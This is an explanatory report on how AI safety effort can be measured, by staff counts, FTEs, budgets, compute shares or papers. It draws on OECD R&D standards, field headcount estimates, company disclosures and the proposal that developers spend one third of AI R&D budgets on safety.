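# Choosing the unit for measuring AI safety effort: headcount, dollars, compute or output

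## What safety effort means and how it can be counted

AI safety effort is the people, money, computing power and work that companies and other organisations put into making AI systems safe. Its counterpart is capabilities work, the research and development (R&D) meant to make AI systems more powerful or efficient. Developers, funders and critics argue over the balance between the two, and most of them eventually cite a figure, such as the number of safety researchers, the dollars spent on safety or the percentage of chips devoted to it.

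Measured safety effort depends heavily on what people count. Suppose one in five of a company's researchers works on safety, mostly through small experiments, while nearly all of its computing power goes into training and running large models. The company's safety effort looks large by headcount but negligible by compute. Counting publications may make it look even larger than headcount does, if the company publishes its safety findings and keeps the rest of its research secret.

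Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says the company cautioned that the percentage does not directly show its overall safety effort, because safety research does not usually need as much computing power as frontier training. The caveat is plausible, and it also suits Anthropic. A reader could test it only with a second figure, such as the number of people who did safety work that week.

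### The four units

The four units in common use are people, money, compute and output.

Headcount is the number of people who do some safety work, however little of their time it takes. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time for a year. Ten engineers who each spend 30% of their year on safety are a headcount of ten and an FTE total of three.

Money is usually measured as R&D spending, which covers pay, computing and other running costs. Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI models, and analysts measure it in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. A new chip does far more work per hour than an old one, so they often convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same total computing power. In practice, output mostly means papers, though one could also count software tools or completed safety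 tests.

Input measures, such as headcount, spending and compute, count the resources a company uses, while output measures, such as the number of papers, count what it produces. Neither kind measures how safe the company's models are.

The inputs also overlap. R&D spending already includes staff salaries and the cost of chips, so adding the three together would count some inputs twice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a company's compute costs for R&D by its total R&D expenditure, as one sign of how far research has been automated. The higher this ratio, the more of the spending goes to compute rather than pay. Two companies with equal safety budgets could therefore differ a good deal in how many people do the work.

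### Amounts, shares and the choice of total

Any of these units can give an amount (60 people) or a share (2% of staff). An amount shows scale but favours large companies. A share corrects for size but depends on the total it is calculated from, which people who quote shares often leave out.

Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, of whom 600 are research staff, and 60 of those researchers work on safety. Suppose it also divides its compute according to the illustrative split in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development: 64% for capabilities R&D, 4% for other R&D such as safety research, and most of the rest for serving customers. If all of that other R&D is safety research, safety accounts for 2% of employees, 10% of research staff, 4% of total compute and about 6% of R&D compute.

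| Total | Safety share |
|---|---|
| All staff | 2% |
| Research staff | 10% |
| All compute | 4% |
| R&D compute | about 6% |

A company that wanted to look good would quote the 10%, and a critic would quote the 2%. Both would be right.

Safety's share can also change when the amount of safety work doesn't. If this company cut capabilities R&D from 64% to 19% of its compute and used the freed chips to serve customers, safety would rise from about 6% to about 17% of R&D compute without gaining any chip-hours. It would still be 4% of all compute. The rise in safety's share of R&D compute matters to someone who worries about the balance between safety and capabilities, but much less to someone who wants to know whether safety researchers have enough chips.

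A similar confusion arises over time, because some figures describe a stock held at one date, such as the staff on the payroll or the chips in the data centre on 31 December, while others describe use over a period, such as a year's FTEs or a week's chip-hours. A safety team that grows steadily from 20 to 60 full-time people during a year has 60 members at the end but supplied only about 40 FTEs of work. In a fast-growing industry, the year-end figure will nearly always make the effort look larger. A company that divides its year-end safety team by its average staff for the year gets a share that doesn't correspond to any actual date.

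### How official statistics count research effort

Statisticians outside AI have dealt with most of these problems for decades. In 1963 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on a standard way of surveying R&D. The current edition of that standard, *Frascati Manual 2015* (OECD, 2015), defines R&D as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

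The manual's headcount is the number of individuals who contribute to an organisation's own R&D. It can be measured on a given date, as an average over the year, or as the total who took part at any point in the year. The OECD prefers a given date because the last version tends to count people twice. The manual's FTE is the hours a person actually spent on R&D divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. A part-time employee who works 40% of normal hours and spends 60% of them on R&D for half a year counts as 0.12 FTE. Nobody can count as more than one FTE in a year, however many hours they work.

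Counting only people whose main job is R&D would understate the effort, and counting everyone who does any R&D would overstate it. The OECD therefore asks for both headcount and FTE, treats FTE as the main figure for international comparison, and uses headcount mainly to describe who the staff are. It also advises leaving out people who spend less than a tenth of their year on R&D, about 20 working days. Without such a minimum, a headcount of safety staff could include many engineers who once helped with a safety test.

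Among support staff, an accountant who works only for one research team counts as R&D personnel, but a general accounts department that handles the team's budget among many others does not, and its cost goes into overheads.

To measure spending, the manual adds up labour costs, other current costs and capital expenditure for R&D that the organisation performs itself. Research that it pays others to do goes under a separate heading, so a company's grants to outside safety researchers would not appear in this total. The manual counts capital purchases in full in the year of purchase and does not depreciate them. An AI developer that buys its research chips would therefore report a large total one year and a small one the next, while a developer that rents the same chips would report a level cost under current spending. When R&D shares a building or a computer with other activities, the OECD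 tells organisations to divide the cost, for instance by the number of R&D staff who use it or the time assigned to R&D.

Readers cannot take these figures from a company's annual report, because the R&D line in financial accounts usually has different coverage and often a different definition. The OECD warns that the two series are generally not comparable. According to the manual, surveys can directly measure only a small part of research outputs, because results may take years to appear and may turn up in another organisation.

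Official statistics have never settled on one unit. According to the OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material*, the manual is the basis for the organisation's published figures on both R&D expenditure and R&D personnel. The manual recommends collecting the two on a single form so that each can be checked against the other. For example, if a laboratory reports 50 FTEs but a wage bill for ten people, at least one figure is wrong.

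### Why every unit needs a rule for what counts

The Frascati Manual defines R&D but has no category for AI safety. Anyone counting safety staff, dollars, chip-hours or papers first has to decide which ones qualify. The hard cases are mixed-purpose work, which serves both safety and capabilities. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do harm and also a better product.

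It can be unclear whether work counts as safety effort even when its purpose is obviously protective. Safeguard classifiers, for example, are models that check inputs or outputs for misuse while a product runs. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, these classifiers use 4% of all compute, as much as all non-capabilities R&D. Neither including them nor counting only research is obviously wrong, but including them would double the company's safety share from 4% to 8% of all compute.

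The best rule for classifying activities depends partly on its purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that could support restrictions on capabilities compute, so they would rather classify a harmless activity as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up capabilities. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how the definition classifies an activity, even when those experts disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities. Someone estimating total safety effort, with no limit to enforce, might well count doubtful cases as safety work, which would produce a larger figure for the same company.

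### What people use a measure for

The most familiar use is comparing companies, which requires them all to define safety work the same way and divide by the same kind of total. For tracking one company over time, an odd definition does little harm as long as the company keeps using it. But a reorganisation that moves a team into or out of the safety division can suddenly make new figures incomparable with earlier ones.

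To check a promise such as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute, an outsider needs to know which total the 20% refers to, what period it covers, and which work counts towards it. If the promise doesn't specify these terms, outsiders can't check it, however accurately they measure the compute later.

A measure of safety effort needs to be most reliable when it is used to enforce a limit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the example of a 10% cap on the compute a company may use for AI R&D, and proposes regular, audited reports of how companies divide their compute. If such a cap exempted safety research, a company would gain by describing capabilities work as safety work. A rough figure that was adequate for public comparison would soon become unreliable under that incentive.

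### Five tests for a unit

In judging the cases that follow, it helps to ask whether the unit tracks effort, whether people can compare it across companies, whether an outsider can check it, whether it is hard to game, and whether it is easy to collect.

A unit tracks effort if the figure rises when a company does more for safety and falls when it does less. Every input measure has trouble doing this, because researchers and compute depend on each other. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, doubling only the researchers multiplies progress by about 1.46, doubling only the compute multiplies it by about 1.37, and doubling both doubles it. The model describes AI software progress in general, and safety research may depend less on compute, but the same problem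 probably applies. A company could double its safety headcount without giving the new staff enough chips, and report twice the effort. Chan and colleagues also point out that efficiency gains let researchers do the same work with fewer operations, so a compute figure can drop while the effort stays the same.

Comparisons across companies fail most often because their categories differ. Chan and colleagues expect this problem with compute, since companies organise their research differently and may put the same job in different categories. They are more hopeful about spending because tax authorities already have standard definitions of R&D. Those definitions would help measure total R&D spending, but they would not separate safety from other R&D.

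Outsiders can find papers and estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn. Compute is harder to see from outside, but Anthropic called it “among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process” in a statement quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). That is true only if an auditor has access to the company. According to Lifland, the auditor must confirm that the compute they can see is used as the company reports and that the company has no other compute.

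A measure of safety effort is easiest to game when relabeling is enough to change it. A company can retitle a job, move a budget line or split one paper into three with almost no work. Chip-hours are harder to invent, but a company can still relabel a computing job. Westover and Sheffield therefore ask for a definition that keeps working even when companies adjust or reframe their activities to escape it.

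Chan and colleagues rate the cost of several related measures. Their subject is the automation of research rather than safety effort, but the records involved are much the same.

| Measure | Feasibility | Commercial or personal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Researchers' time by activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Compute by activity | Moderate to high | High |
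| Compute as a share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |

Most of the raw data already exist. Personnel departments keep staff lists, finance departments track R&D costs, and companies plan their computing closely because it is so expensive. The exception is data on how researchers divide their time among activities, which an exact FTE figure would need. To collect it, companies would have to install tracking software and persuade their researchers to accept it. Secrecy is the larger obstacle for compute, because competitors could learn from the figures how much computing power a company has and how productively it uses it. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

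## Counting people: estimates of AI safety staff

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many people work on AI safety, in posts on the discussion site LessWrong. He began counting because one extra person is likely to add more when fewer people already work on a problem. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (September 2022) put the field at about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones. Until then, people had usually cited a figure of around 100 for the whole field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with 600 on technical work and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

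### How McAleese made the 2025 count

McAleese listed organisations and gave each a founding year, a category and an estimated number of FTEs. The technical list has about 70 entries and 629 FTEs. Three of the organisations had closed by 2025, which leaves 604 FTEs.

For each organisation he checked the team page, LinkedIn, and what it had produced and who was associated with it. He calls the resulting number "an intuitive guess". For the large AI companies he also worked backwards from published research agendas and papers, and he counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This gave 40 FTEs for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, which together make up 85 of the 604, or about 14%. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is the largest technical entry, with 50.

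The non-technical list is more mixed. It includes the European AI Office (50 FTEs), the Centre for the Governance of AI (40) and the campaign group Pause AI (20). It also lists 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind, but has no entry for Anthropic. McAleese also found growth in the number of researchers who tag their Google Scholar profiles with "AI governance", from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Some of that increase probably came from people already in the field adopting the label.

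A reader soon noticed that the table listed Apart Research, a safety research organisation, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese removed the duplicate and corrected the figure to 30, so the error had added 20 FTEs, or about 3% of the technical total. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Such errors do limited harm because some will be too high and others too low. A bad counting rule is worse because it skews every entry in the same direction.

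### What the growth rate measures

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical data and got growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% a year in FTEs. He had no staff figures for earlier years, so he assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff count in each year since its founding. His estimate for 2010 therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which was founded that year.

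A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research then. McAleese's new data showed about 50, which he agreed was too high. The listed organizations founded by 2015 add up to 56 FTEs, including 30 at Google DeepMind.

The same rule distorts the growth rate, since all of the measured growth comes from new organisations. If a safety team expands from 2 people to 40, the spreadsheet lists it at 40 from the start. This makes the totals for earlier years too high, so the real growth rate was probably above 21%.

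In 2022 McAleese used a different rule, which assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly to its current size. That rule would give Anthropic, founded in 2021, about 11 safety researchers in 2022 instead of 40. McAleese thinks the older rule may be more realistic, though it would be inaccurate for organisations that grew quickly and then levelled off.

His figures support several different growth rates for technical staff:

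| Calculation | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| From the 2022 headline (300) to the 2025 headline (600) | 26% |
| Curve fitted to the 2025 list, 2010 to 2025 | 21% |
| The 2025 list only, from 2022 (386) to 2025 (604) | 16% |

The top row mixes real growth with a more thorough search, because McAleese found organisations in 2025 that he had missed in 2022. The bottom row avoids that problem but ignores all growth inside existing teams. The gap is even wider for non-technical staff, with growth of about 71% a year based on the two headline figures and roughly 30% based on the line he fitted to the 2025 list.

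One reader compared the 21% with data on capabilities researchers, whose numbers seemed to be growing by 30–40% a year, and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it because the 21% leaves out the growth of existing teams.

### Whether the count is too low

A different reader argued that the total was far too low. McAleese's 2022 model estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the 2025 model put the number for that same year at more than 100. Revisions to past years were consistently upward, suggesting that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been doing safety work for years. If so, the 2025 figure must be missing people too. The reader estimated the undercount at 50–100%, which would put the true technical total at roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

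McAleese called this a good observation and offered two other explanations: he had included more organisations, and he had changed the rule for past years. Using the published table to apply the 2022 rule to the 2025 list gives about 35 technical FTEs in 2016, which is no higher than the old estimate. The rule change alone can therefore explain the whole revision for that year, which leaves little support for the 50–100% figure.

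The forecast from 2022 is a fairer test. The old model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and the new count was 604, 25% higher. Either the field grew faster than the model predicted or the 2022 list had missed people, and the totals don't show which.

McAleese gave better reasons to suspect an undercount. When a reader asked why Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few safety researchers, he replied that he could be underestimating them because both companies had grown so fast. His count also excludes everyone on capabilities teams, even those who spend two days a week on safety. He acknowledged that large numbers of staff might work on safety some of the time and together could add significantly to a company's real total.

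For the company entries alone to produce a 50% undercount, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would need to have about 387 safety FTEs combined, instead of the 85 counted. A journalist's tally six months later came close to 387.

### Counts inside the companies

Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave what she called a rough estimate of how AI companies are staffed. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

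Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise McAleese's technical total from 604 to 892, an increase of 48%. But the two figures may not cover the same kind of work. Mentat points out that the column does not define "safety role", and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. McAleese put policy staff on his other list and would probably have left out most trust-and-safety staff.

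Most of the disagreement is about OpenAI. Mentat estimates about 200 safety staff there, while McAleese estimates 15. Subtracting those 200 and xAI's two or three from the 373 leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where McAleese had 70. Hiring could explain part of that gap. It is hard to believe that OpenAI's safety staff grew thirteenfold in six months, so the definition of safety staff must account for most of the difference there.

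The 3.4% figure also averages very different companies and depends on their total staff. Mentat mentions a report, three days after the column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount during 2026. If OpenAI did this without hiring anyone for safety, its safety share would fall by almost half even though no safety researcher had left.

The companies could settle these questions by publishing the numbers, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, has asked them to. In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the institute asks companies with teams focused mainly on technical safety research to name each team, describe its work and give its approximate number of technical FTEs. It tells them to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), from longer-term research.

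The institute also tells companies to count each person once, under their primary team. In practice this makes the FTE figure a count of people whose main job is safety, and the OECD warns in its manual that this kind of count will understate research effort. The figure leaves out an engineer on a product team who spends 40% of the year on safety, but counts a safety researcher who spends 40% of the year on product work as one full person.

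Few companies have said how many safety staff they have. Of the seven companies asked in the first round, only OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI responded (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In the answers the institute published in July 2025, xAI reported three full-time equivalents working on AI safety and one on product safety. Zhipu called the matter "company confidential", and OpenAI wrote that it had multiple teams but did not give their size.

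Fortune (2025) reported in December that five of eight companies had answered the next survey. Anthropic, one of the five, listed its alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team and safeguards groups "and more", but gave no staff figure.

It repeated that answer almost word for word in the next round, published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five of the nine companies graded there responded. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, reported "10+" technical FTEs in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams and projects, and Meta named its teams, but neither gave a headcount. No answer from Google DeepMind appears under the question.

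| Company | McAleese, September 2025 (technical FTEs) | Safety staff reported by Mentat, 2026 | Company's own answer to the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | no separate figure | team names only |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 | team names only |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | no separate figure | none shown in 2026 |
| Meta | 5 | not covered | team names only |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 | 4 in July 2025 |
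| Z.ai | not listed | not covered | confidential in 2025, "10+" in 2026 |

McAleese's estimate of 15 people looks low, at least by 2026, because it would leave about two for each subteam OpenAI lists. But the subteam names alone aren't enough to tell whether the right figure is 40 or 200.

The survey gives companies little reason to disclose more about their safety staff. The Future of Life Institute lets them skip any question, asks them not to share confidential information and says in advance that it will publish the responses. A small headcount is also easy to quote against a company. xAI, which gave the most exact answer in 2025, did not respond in 2026, and the institute wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. Anthropic and OpenAI received the two highest overall grades in the same index without disclosing how many safety researchers they employ.

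### Departures from OpenAI

Outsiders can often learn that people have left a company even when they don't know how many work there. Researchers announce their resignations on social media, and former colleagues talk to journalists.

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. The people who had left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. In May, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike had resigned. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote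 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In the statement Goldman quotes, the spokesperson neither disputed Kokotajlo's numbers nor gave others.

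His account is good evidence that OpenAI lost many of its long-term safety researchers within a few months, since Goldman names ten people who left. The figure of 16 is less certain. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months by August, and he had to decide who counted as working on AGI safety. He was also describing a fixed group of people, which can only shrink. To know how much OpenAI's safety effort had changed, a reader would also need the number of people it had hired or moved into safety work over the same period. New hires seldom get as much attention as resignations, so news coverage tends to make any company's safety staff appear to be shrinking.

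The reorganisation also makes the count depend more on whom one includes. Goldman, again citing Kokotajlo, reports that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, and that other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of its current models. A count of the Superalignment team would have been zero by the summer. Kokotajlo counted people by what they worked on and got 16. Including the staff who worked on the safety of current models would have given a higher number.

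Departures still influenced how outsiders judged the company. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". That advice was reasonable if the company had lost the work along with the people, but OpenAI's response to the institute's survey that summer included no staff numbers to check this against.

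### Where staff counts help and where they mislead

The main advantage of counting people is that it takes little effort. McAleese covered more than 100 organisations, including universities, charities, companies and government bodies, using mostly public information. Nobody could do the same for compute, because most of those organisations don't report it.

A headcount is also easy to picture, as Olson's aeroplane shows. When a reader suggested comparing the field with the workforce addressing climate change, McAleese instead chose the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers across some 20 major centres. He argued that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. His comparison figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are only rough guides.

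Part-time contributors are the largest gap in staff estimates, particularly inside AI companies. Suppose a company has a safety team of 60 and another 200 researchers who each spend 15% of their time on safety. An outsider who reads the team page will count 60 people, but the full headcount is 260, and the FTE figure is 90 because the part-time researchers supply 30 FTEs. If those researchers spent only 8% of their time on safety, they would still supply 16 FTEs, but an official headcount would exclude them because they fall below the OECD's 10% minimum. Companies that spread safety work across all their teams will therefore appear to do less of it than companies that keep it in a separate department, even when they do the same amount.

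Only the company can fix this, by asking its researchers how they spend their time. Rough answers would be enough. If all 200 researchers were wrong by five percentage points in the same direction, the total would be off by 10 FTEs, a much smaller error than leaving out all 30.

Staff counts also weight every person equally. When Leike left OpenAI, a headcount would have fallen by one and recovered as soon as the company hired a recent graduate. In February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported that at least four senior people had left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Based on McAleese's figure of 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, his departure is a 2.5% fall. The departure of the team's newest member would produce the same figure, which doesn't account for the projects Sharma led or the junior researchers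 who may have depended on him.

Resources differ even more than seniority. In McAleese's table, the academic group led by David Krueger and the whole of OpenAI each have 15 technical safety FTEs. OpenAI's researchers can potentially run experiments on unreleased models and on far more chips than a university group can afford. AI agents may also do part of their work, which no staff count includes. But a university group can choose its own questions and publish what it finds, whereas Kokotajlo described to Goldman a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. One group may do far more for safety than the other, but their equal staff counts don't show which.

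## Counting money: the one-third budget proposal and company accounts

Spending figures show differences in funding between teams of the same size, which staff counts don't. Money is also the unit used in the well-known target that AI developers should spend at least a third of their R&D budgets on safety.

### The call for one third

The one-third target dates from October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that three winners of the Turing Award, a leading computing prize, had joined a Nobel laureate and more than a dozen academics in asking companies and governments to meet it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on "major tech companies and public funders" to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" towards the R&D challenges the paper describes and "ensuring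 AI safety and ethical use". The paper appeared in *Science* in May 2024.

The paper lists nine such challenges. Five concern making AI reliably safe:

- overseeing models that can produce false but convincing output
- making models behave predictably in new situations
- understanding how models work inside
- reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many populations AI will affect
- preparing for failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory

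The other four concern governance and limiting harm: testing for dangerous capabilities, testing whether a model is inclined to use them, assessing risks to society, and building defences against AI-enabled threats such as cyberattacks.

This list is much broader than the one McAleese used to count staff at the large AI companies. A developer could include its work on bias, and perhaps a security product it sells. Much of the list is also mixed-purpose work, since a model that behaves predictably in new situations is easier to sell.

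Bengio and colleagues argue that developers can't solve these problems just by training bigger models, and that few people have worked on many of them, so extra research could make a real difference. They admit that they don't know whether technical work can succeed in time. They give no calculation for choosing a third rather than a quarter or a half, but they describe the share as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities. That comparison is loose, because a company that spent a third of its R&D budget on safety and the rest on capabilities would spend twice as much on capabilities. The two would be equal only if another third went to other work, such as routine product development.

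Scientists from China and the West made a similar request, also in 2023, in the first statement from their International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. They asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D spending to safety, and they asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

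The two requests would produce different figures for the same company. The IDAIS statement omits "ethical use", so work on bias might not qualify. For governments, it includes governance research and specifies that the money should go to universities and non-profits, which seems to exclude a government's own laboratories. It also doesn't define the budget from which a government should take a third. That could be everything the government spends on AI research, including medical and military projects, or only its grants to outside researchers.

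IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on states to encourage AI safety institutes, emergency preparedness and independent research into verification. Verification also matters for a spending target, because a company that promises to spend a third of its budget on safety decides for itself which expenses count.

### What Anthropic's accounts report

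Private companies seldom publish detailed costs, but a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. On the cover, it describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty does not require a company to spend any particular share of its budget on safety.

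Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Franzen (2026) lists the other main line items in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

| Operating expense, January to June 2026 | Amount | Approximate share |
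|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 53% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | 19% |
| Personnel | $3.15 billion | 19% |
| Remainder | about $1.7 billion | 10% |
| Total | about $17 billion | |

These lines sort costs by what Anthropic bought, but the one-third target depends on what the purchases were for. None of the named lines is for R&D or safety. The compute line almost certainly covers both research and serving customers, because the remaining $1.7 billion looks too small to pay for the computing behind $16.3 billion of sales.

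A reader therefore can't use these lines to work out how much money a third would be. If half of the compute costs and half of the personnel costs went to R&D, the R&D budget for the six months would be about $6 billion and the safety target about $2 billion. If all of these costs went to R&D, the target would be about $4 billion. A published R&D total would let the reader calculate the target, but it wouldn't show how much was spent on safety.

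Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed a more useful figure, their spending on R&D compute, when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable. MiniMax rents all of its R&D compute from cloud companies. Z.ai's figure covers only the fees it pays to outside providers, although it also owns some hardware.

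An auditor checking a one-third promise would need at least four amounts: total R&D pay, total R&D compute, and the part of each that went to safety. Finance departments could probably produce the two totals fairly easily. The safety amounts would depend on how the company counts mixed-purpose work.

### Why a budget share behaves like a compute share

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts compute at 58% of that quarter's revenue, which agrees with Epoch's figure. At that rate, Anthropic would spend almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 total. Epoch estimates that this spending is growing fourfold each year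 at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

No company could expand its research staff at that pace for long, so pay has become a smaller part of the total. Other AI companies show the same pattern as Anthropic. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), a blog post that restates Epoch AI's estimates, puts compute at 57% to 70% of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025. R&D compute alone made up 58% of Z.ai's spending. The Anthropic estimate is the weakest of the three, because Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of the company's projections and couldn't separate out staff costs.

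The effect on a safety budget is easy to calculate. In the first half of 2026, compute made up 74% of Anthropic's combined compute and personnel costs, and personnel made up 26%. Suppose its R&D budget has the same mix and contains nothing else. Then:

safety's share of the budget = 0.74 × its share of compute + 0.26 × its share of pay

Moving ten percentage points of compute to safety raises safety's share of the budget by 7.4 points, compared with only 2.6 points for the same shift in payroll. The formula can also be used to calculate how much compute a company would have to give to safety to bring that share to one third.

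| Safety's share of R&D pay | Share of R&D compute needed to reach one third |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 100% | 10% |

A company that assigned its entire research staff to safety would still miss the one-third target unless it also gave them a tenth of its R&D compute. Anthropic estimated that safety received 6% of R&D compute in one week in July. At that level, safety's share of the budget could not rise above about 30%, however many researchers the company moved to safety.

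The 74% is only a proxy for compute's share of Anthropic's R&D budget. It includes the compute used to serve customers, which is substantial, so the true share may be lower. If only a third of the compute but all of the personnel costs went to R&D, compute would be about half of the R&D budget, and hiring would matter as much as chips. Z.ai's accounts suggest that such an even split is unlikely, at least for a company with few customers to serve.

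This makes the one-third target much more demanding than it probably sounded in 2023. If half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to R&D, a third of that half would be over $1.6 billion. Safety researchers might struggle to find enough useful experiments to run, and Bengio and colleagues say that computing power alone won't solve the problems they raise. A company determined to comply could waste money on oversized experiments.

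There are two replies to this objection. Safety research may use little compute partly because companies have given it little, and large-scale tests or automated safety research could use far more. A company could also reach one third by cutting its spending on capabilities, without spending more on safety.

### What the R&D compute bill pays for

Training a new model is the best-known use of R&D compute but only a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu compared each company's R&D compute spending with the cost of the final training runs for its released models.

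| Company and period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of new ideas, and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain, especially MiniMax's. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12%.

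At all three companies, a third of R&D compute spending would have exceeded the estimated cost of training every model they released. At OpenAI, it would have been about $1.7 billion, over three times the roughly $500 million spent on final training runs.

The split between final training runs and experiments also affects how easily a company could manipulate a safety budget. A final training run is large, ends in a product and clearly counts mainly as capabilities work. Experiments are smaller and far more numerous, and their purpose is often debatable. Since experiments and other exploratory work take most of the money, a company could greatly change its reported safety share by reclassifying them.

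### How prices distort the figure

To estimate what training runs cost, Denain and Wu converted arithmetic operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For ordinary training, they assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The same computation therefore costs nearly five times as much at 15% utilisation and $3.00 per chip-hour as at 35% and $1.50.

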